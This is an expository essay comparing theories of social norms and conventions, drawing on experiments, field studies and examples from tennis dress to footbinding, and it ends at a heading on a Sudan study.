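The two definitions give different results when people are wrong about one another's attitudes. In an office where everyone stays until seven, each employee might want to leave at five and not mind if the others did, but believe that the others would all disapprove. Bicchieri's conditions hold, since they concern what people believe about their colleagues. The definition by Brennan and colleagues is not met, because hardly anyone actually disapproves of leaving early. People stay because they fear a sanction that nobody would impose, so the practice might collapse the first time someone left early and nothing happened.

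People sometimes misjudge what others are willing to do. In a study reported in 1972, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they thought only half of other landlords would be.

In *Social Norms and Social Practices*, Lawless argues that theories such as Bicchieri's, which define norms by individuals' attitudes, wrongly treat the attitudes as more basic than the norms. The objection has some force, since a person can hardly resent a neighbour for shirking a duty unless they share some idea of what neighbours owe one another. But which comes first may not matter much for explaining why a practice lasts.

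### A norm that nobody enforces

Some social scientists define norms by sanctions instead. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, for example, says a norm exists when people usually act in a certain way and others punish them if they don't. To compare this with the attitude view, suppose the four households put their money in sealed envelopes and drop them into a box, so nobody can tell who left an envelope empty. Everyone still thinks everyone should pay, and knows the others think so too.

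The norm is unchanged under Brennan and colleagues' definition, even if every envelope turns out to be empty, but it no longer exists under Axelrod's, because nobody can punish anyone.

People sometimes follow norms when they are almost certain not to be caught breaking them, which seems to count against the sanction view. One reply is that they punish themselves. The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that people absorb their society's norms in childhood and afterwards feel guilt or shame if they break them. But if self-punishment were the only reason people complied, they would act on their own convictions whatever they expected of others. The evidence is against this. In a 1969 study of discrimination, for example, people's behaviour depended mainly on what they believed society expected of them, rather than on what they thought was right.

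Bicchieri has a more plausible explanation. People learn to cooperate in small groups that can watch and punish them, and then carry the behaviour into new situations as a default. They drop it only if it is clearly too burdensome. On this view, a household may fill its envelope out of a habit learned where others could see. The habit could outlast the sanctions for some time, but we would expect it to weaken as the household noticed how little was in the box.

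The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described a different response to a norm in a 1972 book about the Ik of Uganda, who were starving at the time. According to Turnbull, they hunted alone to avoid sharing their catch. An observer would have seen very little sharing, yet the hunters' efforts to avoid company make sense only if there was still a norm of sharing. Later researchers disputed much of Turnbull's picture of the Ik, but people behave similarly when they cross the street to avoid a charity collector. This behaviour fits the attitude view, since the norm exists although few people follow it. It also fits the sanction view, because people are avoiding the unpleasantness of refusing someone face to face.

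An experiment by Bicchieri and Alex Chavez varied how easily people could hide what they had done. One person proposed a division of $10, and if the responder rejected it, neither got anything. The proposer could choose an equal split, $8 for themselves and $2 for the responder, or a coin toss between the two. Most participants thought that others would consider both the equal split and the coin toss fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when the responder could see whether they had used it. When the responder could see only the resulting division, a deliberate choice of $8 looked the same as a result of the coin toss. Proposers still knew what others thought was fair, but their most common choice in this condition was to take the $8.

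Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) provide further evidence in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*. Groups of four could contribute to a shared pool, and each member got back a fifth of every unit contributed, rather than the two fifths in the example of the lane. The group therefore lost 0.2 units for every unit contributed. Players contributed an average of 3.4 units per round when they could punish one another, compared with 0.7 when they could not.

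Abbink and colleagues tested whether the players shared a norm, since the players might have been using penalties just to extort money from one another. They gave the instructions to new participants and asked how socially appropriate each possible contribution was. They offered a reward for matching the most common answer, so participants had reason to report what they thought others believed. In every version, with or without punishment, more than half rated contributing nothing as inappropriate.

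Most people condemned contributing nothing in both versions of the game, but players contributed nearly five times as much when they could punish. This is good evidence that attitudes alone may not maintain a costly behaviour, though it isn't conclusive because the raters were not the players. Sanctions may also help to maintain attitudes. Some raters first saw the record of an actual game. Among those who saw games with punishment, raters who saw more of it more strongly condemned contributing nothing, but this result comes from only 30 people.

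The attitude view seems right that a group can have a standard that nobody enforces, but the sanction view usually better explains why people keep *doing* something that is a burden to them. Attitudes still matter because they explain why people punish without being paid to, and they distinguish a norm from a mere threat. A gang that beats up shopkeepers who refuse to pay it is imposing a penalty, but few people in the neighbourhood think the shopkeepers *ought* to pay.

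### Punishment can stabilise almost anything

The money-losing pool illustrates a theoretical result by Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. They considered "moralistic" people, who cooperate, punish those who don't, and also punish those who fail to punish. If punishment is harsh enough, a population of such people is stable, meaning that a few newcomers who behave differently do worse and so do not spread. Boyd and Richerson also found that this works for any behaviour that disadvantages the individual, whether or not it benefits the group, hence the "anything else" in the title.

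To see why, we can replace the repair fund with a rule that every household must burn a £10 note on New Year's Eve. If a household refuses, each of the other three does £4 of damage to it, at a cost of £1 to itself. They do the same to any household that doesn't join in the punishment.

A household that burns its note loses £10, and one that refuses loses £12. A household that doesn't help punish a neighbour for refusing saves £1, but then loses at least £8 when the others punish it. Each household therefore does best to obey and to punish, although everyone would be £10 better off if they all stopped. The expected penalty only has to exceed what a person saves by disobeying. The same was true of the lane, where the £16 of benefits from each payment played no part in making the fine effective.

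This helps explain how practices such as duelling can last among people who would be better off without them. In *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, Gintis (2001) similarly finds that norms can be stable even when they lower the payoffs of both individuals and groups. His model combines biological and economic approaches.

Boyd and Richerson's result is about which behaviours can last once they are common. It does not imply that all behaviours are equally likely to become common, or that people are equally willing to punish for any reason. Contributing to a shared pool looks generous, and the players who lost money by contributing may have brought a norm of sharing from everyday life. Nobody has shown that the same players would have punished one another for failing to burn banknotes.

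Other experiments suggest that people do have leanings about what to punish. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) tests whether people punish mainly to discourage defection, however common it is, or punish whatever departs from what most people do. The results favour the first explanation. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, however, discusses findings by Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues that in some places people also punish those who contribute generously, even though the punishers benefit from the contributions. This was more common in countries with lower incomes and a weaker rule of law, although the correlation does not show which causes which.

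If sanctions can sustain many different behaviours, an arbitrary behaviour is not necessarily a convention. A club that turns away men without ties could have required waistcoats with about the same result, so its rule is arbitrary in the same way as driving on the right. But if the club stopped turning men away and members stopped showing disapproval, many men would leave their ties at home on a hot day.

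| | Would fade without sanctions | Would continue without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| **Another pattern would have done as well** | Wearing a tie at the club | Driving on the right |
| **No other pattern would have done as well** | Paying to repair the lane | Cutting bread with a knife |

The entry for the lane is a simplification, because even a useful norm can have arbitrary details. The group is better off if the households pay, but they could share the cost in several ways. When Reuben and Riedl allowed punishment, some groups settled on everyone contributing as much as possible, and others on contributions that were fair relative to one another's. A survey of people outside the experiment found support for both kinds of rule.

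*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the content of norms in general as largely arbitrary. Even if the club's members learned to frown at open collars by copying older members, someone who wants men to stop wearing ties would do better to get the members to stop frowning than to point out that waistcoats are just as good.

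### Who bears the cost of punishing?

Confronting a neighbour who hasn't paid is unpleasant and may start a feud. Suppose this is as bad as losing £3, and that it persuades the neighbour to pay £10. In the lane of four households, the one that speaks up gains £4 from the repairs and comes out £1 ahead. It would do better still if another household spoke up, because it would then keep the full £4.

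The problem is worse in a large group. If 100 households shared the same £16 of benefits, each would gain only 16 pence from a neighbour's payment. Nobody would spend £3 to gain 16 pence, although the group would benefit. People who contribute but leave the punishing to others are called *second-order free riders*. If they do better than punishers, we would expect punishers to become rarer, and eventually there may be too few to keep the others contributing.

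Henrich and Boyd criticise three common answers. One is that a state or other institution does the punishing, but people cooperated before there were states, and in many small societies today the state plays little part. Another is that punishers lose nothing by punishing, but anyone who tries to harm someone else loses at least a little. The third is that people also punish those who don't punish, as in Boyd and Richerson's model. Someone must then punish those who don't punish the non-punishers, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd find this infinite series coherent but compare it to a mathematical trick.

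Their own answer is that people learn partly by copying whatever is common. In their model, people also copy those who are doing well. Let α be the weight they put on copying common behaviour, and 1 − α the weight on copying success. If a share *p* of the population behaves in a certain way, and *d* is the payoff advantage of doing so, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the behaviour spreads when

(1 − α)*d* + α(2*p* − 1) > 0.

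When nearly everyone contributes, *p* is close to 1 and the second term is close to α. Without punishment, contributing has the worst possible score, *d* = −1, so it lasts only if α is more than 1/2. Henrich and Boyd consider such a large α unrealistic, because with conformity that strong no new practice could spread, however good.

Punishing is much easier to sustain. When nearly everyone contributes, punishers have to act only when somebody slips up, so they are barely worse off than people who never punish. Their disadvantage is roughly the rate of mistakes multiplied by what the punisher loses by punishing and divided by what the punished person loses. If people slip up once in 100 times, and the punisher loses a quarter as much as the person punished, *d* is about −1/400. An α of about 0.0025, which is a very slight tendency to copy the majority, is then enough to keep people punishing,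 and the punishment keeps them contributing.

This ingenious answer requires no infinite series. But it starts from a population where most people already punish, so it explains why punishment persists better than it explains how punishment began. The same slight conformity would preserve the punishment of households that refused to burn their banknotes. Henrich and Boyd suggest that cooperative norms became widespread because groups with them did better than groups without them.

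Another answer is that people punish together. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, assume that the total burden of punishing someone falls as more people join in, and that people act only if enough others are willing. Suppose that confronting a neighbour alone costs £12, but three households that go together pay only £2 each. Since each gains £4 from the neighbour's contribution, all three have reason to go. If they agree to go only when all three are willing, none can stay at home and still benefit. If one refuses, the others stay at home too and lose very little. In their model, punishers of this kind can spread even when they are rare, which addresses the weakness in Henrich and Boyd's account. A larger group may have more volunteers than it needs, and some people can then leave the punishing to others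 again.

People who punish cheats may also gain a reputation as trustworthy partners. Alternatively, Bowles and Gintis propose in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* that people may be disposed to punish even at a loss to themselves. They support this with experiments in which people spend their own money to punish those who break norms.

In 2012 Guala questioned how far the results of such experiments apply outside the laboratory. People in the experiments will pay to punish others when the experimenter gives them the chance. But Guala found little evidence that small societies rely on punishment that burdens the person who carries it out, and thought that they mostly use less burdensome methods.

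Punishment in the broad sense is common. In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues examined descriptions of 60 mostly nonindustrial societies. They found that people other than the victim punished offenders in about 94 per cent of these societies, and that victims retaliated in about 67 per cent. People were more likely to punish on behalf of relatives in societies where kinship ties mattered more.

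These figures do not refute Guala, because Garfield and colleagues count as a sanction anything that leaves the offender worse off, including gossip and ridicule, whether or not the punisher loses anything by it. Gossiping about a neighbour who never pays for the lane may take little effort or risk, and some people enjoy it. If most sanctions are like that, the burden on punishers is a smaller obstacle to norms than the models suggest. It would still matter when the offender is powerful or violent, since even gossiping about them can be dangerous.

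## Conventions without norms and norms without conventions

Precedent and disapproval can each keep a behaviour going without the other. Millikan observes that in many circles white is the conventional colour for tennis even though nobody cares what the players wear. Few people gossip about someone who plays in a blue shirt, whereas neighbours may gossip about a household that never pays for the lane. Some behaviours depend on both precedent and disapproval, and others on neither.

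| | Disapproval or punishment helps | Nobody minds departures |
|---|---|---|
| **Precedent helps** | Calling strangers "vous" in French | Wearing white for tennis in the park |
| **Precedent does not help** | Going outside to smoke on the first day of a ban | Opening an umbrella in the rain |

### Testing the four examples

People who dress up for tennis in the park wear white because tennis players have long done so. White is cool in the sun, but so is pale yellow, and if earlier players had worn pale yellow, these players probably would too. No one disapproves of players who wear other colours, so removing disapproval, as the sanction test does, would not change what these players wear.

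Smoking in pubs became illegal in England on 1 July 2007. That evening, smokers went out to the pavement, although many had previously smoked at the bar. Precedent would have kept them indoors. They went outside because the law had changed and anyone who ignored it risked a £50 penalty. People who started smoking later may have learned to go outside by watching others, so precedent may well play a larger part now.

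Millikan's example of a pattern that comes from law alone is the procedure for becoming a US citizen. This is a less clear case of a norm, because an applicant who refuses to take the oath remains a foreigner, and nobody has to disapprove. People take the oath because they want citizenship and the law requires the oath for it.

A norm can also exist when few people follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Margaret Gilbert's example of a social circle that has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, though hardly anyone sends them any more. Lewis would have to deny that this is a convention, because he requires nearly everyone to conform. If hosts grumble about guests who don't write, the circle still has a norm. The few guests who do write model their notes on earlier ones, so Millikan could call those notes conventional.

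*Norms and Conventions* (Southwood and Eriksson 2011) repeatedly uses the example of French speakers calling strangers "vous" rather than "tu". Precedent explains the choice of "vous", which is also the plural "you", whereas Italians politely address one person with a word that also means "she". But a stranger may take offence at "tu", which gives people a further reason to avoid it. If nobody minded, many might start using "tu" with strangers, much as Swedes largely gave up formal address around 1970.

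People open umbrellas in the rain to stay dry, and they would do so whatever their neighbours did. But a group can still have a norm against carrying them. Until 2019, the US Marine Corps did not let men in uniform carry umbrellas.

### What sanctions add to a convention

Millikan accepts that sanctions often reinforce conventional patterns, and that some cultures frown on every departure from convention, but she says that this "has no bearing on their conventionality". Disapproval of alternatives does not change where an act got its form. Someone who plays in white in the park and later at a strict club faces a new penalty for wearing blue, but in both places the practice of wearing white comes from the same earlier players.

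In another of her examples, a chess player could stop after any move and start playing dolls with the pieces. The player would no longer be playing chess, but would not have broken any of its rules. If the others present won't allow it, they are relying on etiquette or tournament rules.

Millikan is right about where the form of an act comes from, but sanctions can take over from precedent in keeping the act going, even when the behaviour looks the same. The All England Club requires players at Wimbledon to dress almost entirely in white. The same professionals wear colours at most other tournaments, and many would probably wear them at Wimbledon if the club allowed it. The club chose white because of precedent, but the players now wear it mostly because of the rule.

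### Lewis's argument that conventions are norms

Lewis argued in 1969 that any convention is also a norm that people enforce.

His argument is easiest to follow with one of his own examples. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes without warning. Residents soon had a convention that the original caller rang back while the other person waited. Lewis says that it lasted for a decade or so, until the cutoffs ended. Suppose that Ada has rung Ben and the line goes dead. Applied to them, the argument, which Valković (2018), in *Normativity in Lewis' and Bicchieri's Accounts of Conventions and Norms*, sets out in detail, runs roughly as follows:

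1. Nearly everyone in Oberlin follows the convention, so Ben will wait.
2. Ada prefers to ring back if Ben is waiting.
3. Ben also prefers that she ring back, and has good reason to expect it.
4. Ada has reason to believe all of this.
5. Other things being equal, people ought to do what satisfies their own preferences. They also ought to do what satisfies other people's, especially when those people reasonably expect it.
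6. So, other things being equal, Ada ought to ring back.
7. Ben has reason to believe that Ada knows all this.
8. If she doesn't ring, he will therefore conclude that she has knowingly acted against his preferences and her own. He will tend to think badly of her, and may reproach or distrust her.

The first six steps lead to an "ought", and the last two to a sanction. Someone could accept the "ought" and still doubt that Ben would reproach Ada.

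Valković, who defends Lewis, points out that the fifth step combines two principles, ordinary prudence and a moral principle about considering other people, and that neither comes from the convention itself. Lewis claims only that they give people a *presumptive* reason to conform, which other reasons can outweigh. In Valković's example, an official in a corrupt society expects a bribe and would prefer to get one. That gives a visitor some reason to pay, but a conviction that bribery is wrong can easily outweigh it. Some people would deny that the official's wishes give the visitor any moral reason.

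A prudential reason is also much weaker than an obligation. In *Use theories of meaning between conventions and social norms*, Staudacher (2010) notes that nobody disputes that conventions give people prudential reasons to conform. He thinks the dispute is about whether anyone is in a position to *demand* conformity. In one of his examples, people from Denver wear green buttons and people from Dallas wear red ones to recognise each other. We could recommend a green button to someone from Denver, but we could not demand that they wear it.

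The eighth step is weaker still. When Ada doesn't ring back, Ben may think that the line is faulty or that she had nothing more to say. People who act against their own interests tend to puzzle others more than they offend them. Ben has more reason to be annoyed if he has waited by the telephone for half an hour, because he has lost that time. How much people disapprove of a departure from a convention probably depends on how much it harms them, and the harm varies greatly between conventions.

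Lewis's argument fails at the third step for tennis in the park, because the other players have no preference about anyone's shirt. Lewis could reply that wearing white is therefore not a convention in his sense, but his argument would still leave out many of the patterns that Millikan calls conventions.

### Gilbert on the right to rebuke

Gilbert accepts that people who share a convention of Lewis's kind may come to treat it as a norm, but argues that rational people could meet all his conditions without ever doing so or trying to enforce anything. Southwood and Eriksson think this shows that conventions need not be norms. Gilbert instead concludes that Lewis has missed part of what people ordinarily mean by a convention, because she thinks that a convention in that sense always prescribes behaviour.

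On her account, a group has a convention when its members *jointly accept* a principle of action, such as "guests are to send a thank-you note". She explains this in terms of *joint commitment*. The members together commit to upholding the principle as a body, and no member can cancel the commitment alone. Each member then owes it to the others to conform, so the others are entitled to demand conformity and to rebuke anyone who doesn't.

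In *Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert illustrates this kind of entitlement with Marta and José, who are out for a walk together. If José stops, Marta has the standing to demand that he keep walking and to rebuke him for stopping. Gilbert thinks that her standing to demand, her standing to rebuke and José's obligation to keep walking are three descriptions of the same relation between them. In *Social Convention Revisited* (2008), she adds that not everyone has the standing to rebuke a given person, so a stranger who told José to keep up with Marta would be overstepping. She also denies that owing someone an action is in itself a moral requirement. José may owe Marta his company on the walk even if nothing of moral importance depends on it.

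Gilbert's account can explain why Ben would be entitled to complain about Ada, while Lewis's eighth step predicts only that he might be irritated with her. Gilbert's account can also explain why a host might complain about a missing thank-you note when most guests no longer send them. The members can still be committed to a principle that they mostly neglect.

Tennis whites are also a problem for Gilbert. Nobody in the park rebukes a player in blue, and it is hard to believe that anyone would be entitled to. If one player told another "you owe us a white shirt", the other might reasonably ask who "us" was. Gilbert could say that the players have a right to rebuke but never use it, though there seems to be no evidence for this right apart from her theory. It would be simpler to say that her account covers only some conventions.

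Andrei Marmor (1996) raises two further objections in *On convention*. The first is that joint acceptance does not distinguish conventions from many other rules that people follow. The members of a chess club might jointly accept a rule against cheating, but the rule would not be a convention, because cheating would not have done just as well. The second is that joint acceptance does not explain what reason people have to conform. He thinks Lewis gives a good but limited answer to that question. *Are There Any Conventional Obligations* raises the related difficulty that conforming to conventions as such has no intrinsic value. If so, the fact that a convention requires something is not in itself a reason to do it, and the reason must come from elsewhere, such as the harm that a departure would do.

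The disagreement is partly about words. Staudacher suggests that Lewis was thinking of people who want only to coordinate, while Gilbert was thinking of customs in which people expect things of one another. Gilbert calls the two accounts "not incompatible" and thinks that both help to explain how people achieve some social order. Whichever definition we choose, we would still need experiments to find out how often people who merely coordinate come to disapprove of those who don't.

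### Lunch at Imelda's Inn

Southwood and Eriksson argue that norms and conventions differ in kind. They define conventions much as Lewis does, but without requiring everyone to conform. They define norms by shared attitudes, as they later did with two colleagues in *Explaining Norms*.

They describe a group of friends who meet for lunch at Imelda's Inn every Friday at noon. Another restaurant or half past twelve would have suited them just as well. They keep to the arrangement because each wants to see the others and expects to find them there. But they were raised by moralistic, demanding parents, and they all loathe binding social arrangements. If any of them came to feel required to turn up, they would stop enjoying the lunches and no longer come. They all know this about one another.

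A group of friends might have a convention of meeting that lasts only because they have no norm of turning up. Southwood and Eriksson conclude that no convention has to involve a norm. They argue that even the convention of driving on one side of the road could survive among people who did not believe that anyone must do anything.

Only some of Lewis's premises hold in this example. The first four do, because the friends want to come if the others do, want one another to come and know all this. Each also has a prudent reason to come, so half of the fifth premise holds, as does a weak "ought" in the sixth. The other half of the fifth, about satisfying other people's preferences, is a moral principle that Lewis adds from outside. It may well be true, but here it requires nobody to come, since the friends want one another's company only if it is optional. The seventh premise is true, but the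 eighth is false, because the others don't think any worse of a friend who stays away. Lewis was therefore wrong that conventions are *by definition* norms that people enforce.

The example does not refute the weaker claim that conventions *tend* to become norms, since one imagined group cannot disprove a tendency. It also works only if the friends are rather unusual, because most people would find it hard not to mind sitting alone for an hour at a table for six. Southwood and Eriksson accept that norms often grow out of conventions. Once everyone drives on the left, for instance, driving on the right risks other people's lives, and most groups already have a norm against that.

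Southwood and Eriksson also argue that there can be norms without conventions. In one of their examples, Moldovans generally accept that nobody should urinate in public swimming pools, and each knows that the others accept it. Many of them do it anyway, but they feel guilty and are shocked to discover that someone else does too. Southwood and Eriksson count this as a norm that would still exist even if most people broke it, whereas a convention would disappear if people stopped acting on it.

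Someone might object that the real norm is to disapprove of people who urinate in pools, and that Moldovans do follow this one. Southwood and Eriksson answer that people would object mainly to the act, and only secondarily to a bystander who refused to condemn it. This seems right. As with the sealed envelopes, though, the standard may have little effect on behaviour, since swimmers can rarely tell who is responsible.

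Their other example avoids this problem because everybody can see what happens. They imagine that all Australians secretly want everyone to go naked on the beach but accept that nobody may. People stay covered although they would rather not, so covering up satisfies no shared preference, as a convention of Lewis's kind would. The sanction test is clear here, since clothes would presumably come off if people stopped disapproving. Precedent still influences what they wear, such as bikinis rather than the woollen bathing suits of a century ago.

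### Behaviour with two supports

A norm can support a convention that might have survived without it. Southwood and Eriksson say this is useful because people make mistakes or act irrationally, and their desires vary from week to week. Knowing that others will hold them to account may keep them to the convention when self-interest alone would not.

An invented tennis club shows how two supports combine. Looking like a proper tennis player is worth £5 to each member, and the club fines anyone who doesn't wear white £4 a game. But playing in whatever shirt is clean saves trouble worth £3.

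| What supports wearing white | Advantage of white over any clean shirt | What the member wears |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent and the fine | £5 + £4 − £3 = £6 | White |
| Precedent only | £5 − £3 = £2 | White |
| The fine only | £4 − £3 = £1 | White |
| Neither | −£3 | Any clean shirt |

Suppose the members of a tennis club wear white both because tennis players usually do and because the club fines anyone who doesn't. Either reason is enough on its own, so they would still wear white if the club abolished the fine, or if it kept the fine and they stopped caring how tennis players usually dress. Someone who saw only one of these changes might wrongly conclude that the reason removed had never mattered, but the members would stop wearing white if both reasons disappeared.

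The precedent test and the sanction test each remove one support and leave the other in place. If either support is enough to sustain a behaviour, both tests will show no change, just as they would if the behaviour needed neither. This is why the tennis club and the bread knife give the same results. Removing both supports together distinguishes the two cases, because the tennis players would then change their shirts, while the family would still cut its bread with a knife.

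Even when removing one support has no visible effect, it makes the behaviour easier to upset. Suppose a sponsor starts giving away good coloured shirts, so wearing something other than white is worth £7 instead of £3. With both supports, white still has an advantage of £5 + £4 − £7 = £2. If the club has already abolished the fine, white is £2 worse, and the members switch to coloured shirts. They may blame the sponsor, but the free shirts would have made no difference if the fine had still been in place.

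Members of a real club would differ in how much they cared about looking the part. A few might care little and switch to colours as soon as the fine ended. As white became less common, others might feel less need to wear it, so the full effect of abolishing the fine could take several seasons to appear.

Money is a more important example. According to Lewis, traders accept a currency because they expect others to accept it from them, and the law adds a penalty, since a creditor who refuses legal tender can no longer enforce the debt. He thinks this penalty, like traffic fines, makes no important difference. The Iraqi government withdrew some of its older banknotes in 1993, but people in the Kurdish-run north, outside its control, went on using them for about ten years. This is good evidence that traders' expectations were enough to keep the notes in use after the withdrawal. It is much weaker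 evidence that the law had never mattered, because the notes' legal status may have helped to persuade people to accept them in the first place, before anyone had spent them.

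## Experiments and field studies that tell conventions from norms

When the Iraqi government withdrew its old banknotes, it removed the legal support for a convention but left people's expectations in place. In a laboratory, researchers can test a theory by removing a support and comparing how people behave with and without it.

### When breaking the pattern pays

In *How history and convention create norms*, Guala and Mittone (2010) studied whether people who have coordinated for a while become reluctant to break the pattern when they could earn more by breaking it. They used the three-player game with the red and blue buttons, in which a match earned each player 10 tokens. Once a group had matched, it nearly always kept matching.

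Before the tenth and last round, one member of each group learned privately that the payoffs had changed. If this player kept to the group's colour, all three would earn 200 tokens. Switching would earn the player 300 and the other two nothing. The others didn't know about the change, so the player could count on them to choose the usual colour. They would find out afterwards, but everyone was anonymous and the game would be over. A token was worth three cents, so switching gained the player €3 and cost each partner €6.

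Only 29 per cent of the tempted players switched. The earlier rounds may not explain this, because many people would refuse to take €6 from each of two strangers to gain €3 anyway. To test whether the earlier rounds mattered, Guala and Mittone ran a version without them. Two players chose a colour, and the third saw their choices before making the same choice between 200 tokens for everyone and 300 for themselves alone. In this version, 68 per cent switched.

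Without any shared history, 32 per cent kept to the others' colour, presumably out of fairness or kindness. After nine rounds of pressing the same button together, 71 per cent did so, and the repetition seems to have added 39 percentage points. In their working paper *An Experimental Study of Conventions and Norms*, Guala and Mittone attribute the 32 per cent to "external" norms of fairness and the increase to an "intrinsic" power that conventions acquire through repetition.

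Guala argued in 2013 that this result counts against Lewis, who held that people ought to follow a convention because doing so serves both their own preferences and other people's. In the tenth round, self-interest favoured switching. The version without a history gives a rough measure of the effect of concern for others alone, and that effect is much smaller. Guala concludes that playing together creates a further pressure to conform, which Lewis's model leaves out. He does not claim to know whether this pressure comes from the kind of joint commitment Gilbert describes or from something else.

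Habit is a simpler explanation. Guala rejects it partly because small changes in payoffs easily upset coordination in other experiments. He also cites a 2012 follow-up by Hodgson and colleagues, the closest thing to a replication, in which players faced four tempting rounds and did not conform significantly less in the fourth than in the first. This is modest evidence, since four rounds may be too few to break a habit, and any real difference may have been too small to detect.

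Loyalty to the other players is harder to rule out. Guala and Mittone had a computer make the partners' moves, so that the tempted player had no kind choice to repay, and found no difference. But the three had already helped one another earn money in earlier rounds. Guala cites an experiment by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin in which people could share money equally with someone or keep it all. 78 per cent kept it all when the other person had no part in the game, compared with 44 per cent when the other person had first chosen to leave the decision to them. This drop of 34 points is almost as large as the effect of the nine rounds, although the game had no convention.

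An experiment could separate the two explanations by moving the tempted player, before the last round, to a new group that had settled on the same colour. A player attached to the pattern would still hesitate to switch, while a player loyal to the old partners would hesitate less.

The samples were also fairly small. If Guala reports the colour choices of everyone who played the repeated game, there were 141 players, and only 47 of them faced the temptation. Chance could then move a figure of 29 per cent by about 13 points either way, which is not enough to explain a gap of 39 points.

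Nobody could punish a player who switched, so the experiment shows at most that precedent can make people feel bound, not that they would sanction one another. Experimenters could test for sanctions by letting the disappointed partners pay to fine the player who switched, and seeing whether they paid more after a shared history.

### Children who object

Young children often object when someone departs from a pattern, even a pointless one. In 2008 Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello taught two- and three-year-olds simple invented games. In one, "daxing" meant moving a block in a particular way. A puppet then asked to join in and made a mistake. Children of both ages protested or tried to correct the puppet, the three-year-olds more explicitly. They did so less when the same action was not a mistake, for example after the puppet had announced that it was going to do something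 else.

The children objected to the puppet's mistake even though it harmed nobody and spoiled nobody's turn. This does not obviously fit Lewis's account, in which people resent departures from a convention because those departures frustrate their preferences. The children may have been objecting to a false description. A puppet that says it is daxing and does something else is a little like a person who points at a cow and says "horse". The children were more tolerant of the puppet that announced another activity, which was more like Millikan's chess player who starts playing dolls with the pieces.

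An adult had also taught these children the game, which may have suggested that there was a right way to play. In a 2016 study by Marco Schmidt and colleagues, three-year-olds saw an adult do something new, without any instruction or sign that it was the proper thing to do, and many still protested when a puppet did it differently. In an earlier study by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, three-year-olds protested more when a member of their own group broke the rules of a game than when an outsider did. When someone was harmed, they did not protest less if an outsider was responsible. This suggests that they already regarded the rules of a game as binding only on the group that has them.

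Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho (2017) asked when children infer what a group's members should do from what the group does. They told children aged 4 to 13, and some adults, about two imaginary groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who did harmless things differently, such as eating different berries. Children tended to disapprove of a Hibble who ate the Glerks' kind of berry, and younger children disapproved more. Whether the groups cooperated or competed made little difference. A further study indicated that the children were reasoning about what the group regularly did, not about what one individual usually did. Roberts and colleagues later found a similar tendency in China.

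Some of these children may have assumed that Hibbles had a good reason for their diet, perhaps that the other berries made them ill. If so, they were criticising poor technique, as they might criticise someone who cut bread with a fork, rather than enforcing a norm. Telling the children that both kinds of berry were equally good for everyone would help to separate these explanations. It is also easier to call an imaginary Hibble's behaviour "not OK" than to confront a friend.

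Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues came closer to real enforcement in 2022. They taught a sorting game to 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies, and each child then watched a peer who seemed to be breaking its rules. In every society, children intervened more often than when the peer followed the rules, but societies differed in how often children intervened and whether they used words or gestures. Their interventions predicted whether the peer adopted their way of sorting. This is good evidence that people readily impose sanctions on departures from an arbitrary pattern, but it does not show that adult conventions would collapse without sanctions, because the children were enforcing a rule they had only just learned.

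### Cutting as a marriage convention

The difference between a convention and a norm matters in practice when people want to end a harmful custom such as female genital cutting. This means removing or injuring part of a girl's genitals for no medical reason. It has no known health benefits and can cause severe pain, infection, infertility and death. More than 200 million women and girls alive today have undergone it.

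Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, compared infibulation with footbinding in China, where for about a thousand years families bent and bandaged their daughters' feet to keep them small. The Manchu emperors tried to abolish footbinding in 1665 and failed, despite harsh penalties. Some Chinese parents thought the custom useless but bound their daughters' feet anyway, because otherwise the girls might not marry well. Mackie argued that both practices were self-enforcing conventions of the marriage market, because no family could safely stop alone, even though all would be better off if they stopped together.

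In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised both not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Other societies followed. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. Mackie predicted that similar pledges would also help to end genital cutting.

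The speed with which footbinding ended fits a convention well, but a new cause that reached every family at about the same time could also explain it. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, whose 2017 book draws on interviews with about 1,800 elderly women, argue that footbinding kept girls sitting at handwork such as spinning, and that the practice ended as factory-made cloth made this work less valuable.

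The convention account of cutting does make a prediction that researchers can test. Let *b* be what a family gains from a successful marriage and *c* what it loses by cutting, including the daughter's suffering, with *b* greater than *c*. Families meet at random, and a marriage succeeds only if both families cut or neither does. If a share *q* of families cut, a cutting family can expect *qb* − *c*, and a family that does not cut can expect (1 − *q*)*b*. Cutting is better when

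*q* > (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*).

With *b* = 10 and *c* = 4, for example, the threshold is 70 per cent. When everyone cuts, each family gets 6, and a family that stops alone gets 0. If 40 per cent of families stop together, they get 4 each and those still cutting get 2, so the rest have reason to stop too. When nobody cuts, every family gets 10.

If all families practise cutting at first, the share that must stop is just over (*b* − *c*)/(2*b*), which is always less than half. Mackie likewise says in *Female Genital Cutting* that the critical mass "definitely need not be a majority". If the pledging families also arrange marriages among themselves, an even smaller group might be enough.

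A rate between 0 and 100 per cent can be an equilibrium only at the threshold itself, and that equilibrium is unstable. If slightly more families cut, cutting becomes the better choice and spreads, and if slightly fewer do, it dies out. Within a group of families that marry one another, either nearly all or nearly none should therefore cut. If many such groups are ranked by rate, there should be a gap between the low rates and the high ones.

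### The test in Sudan

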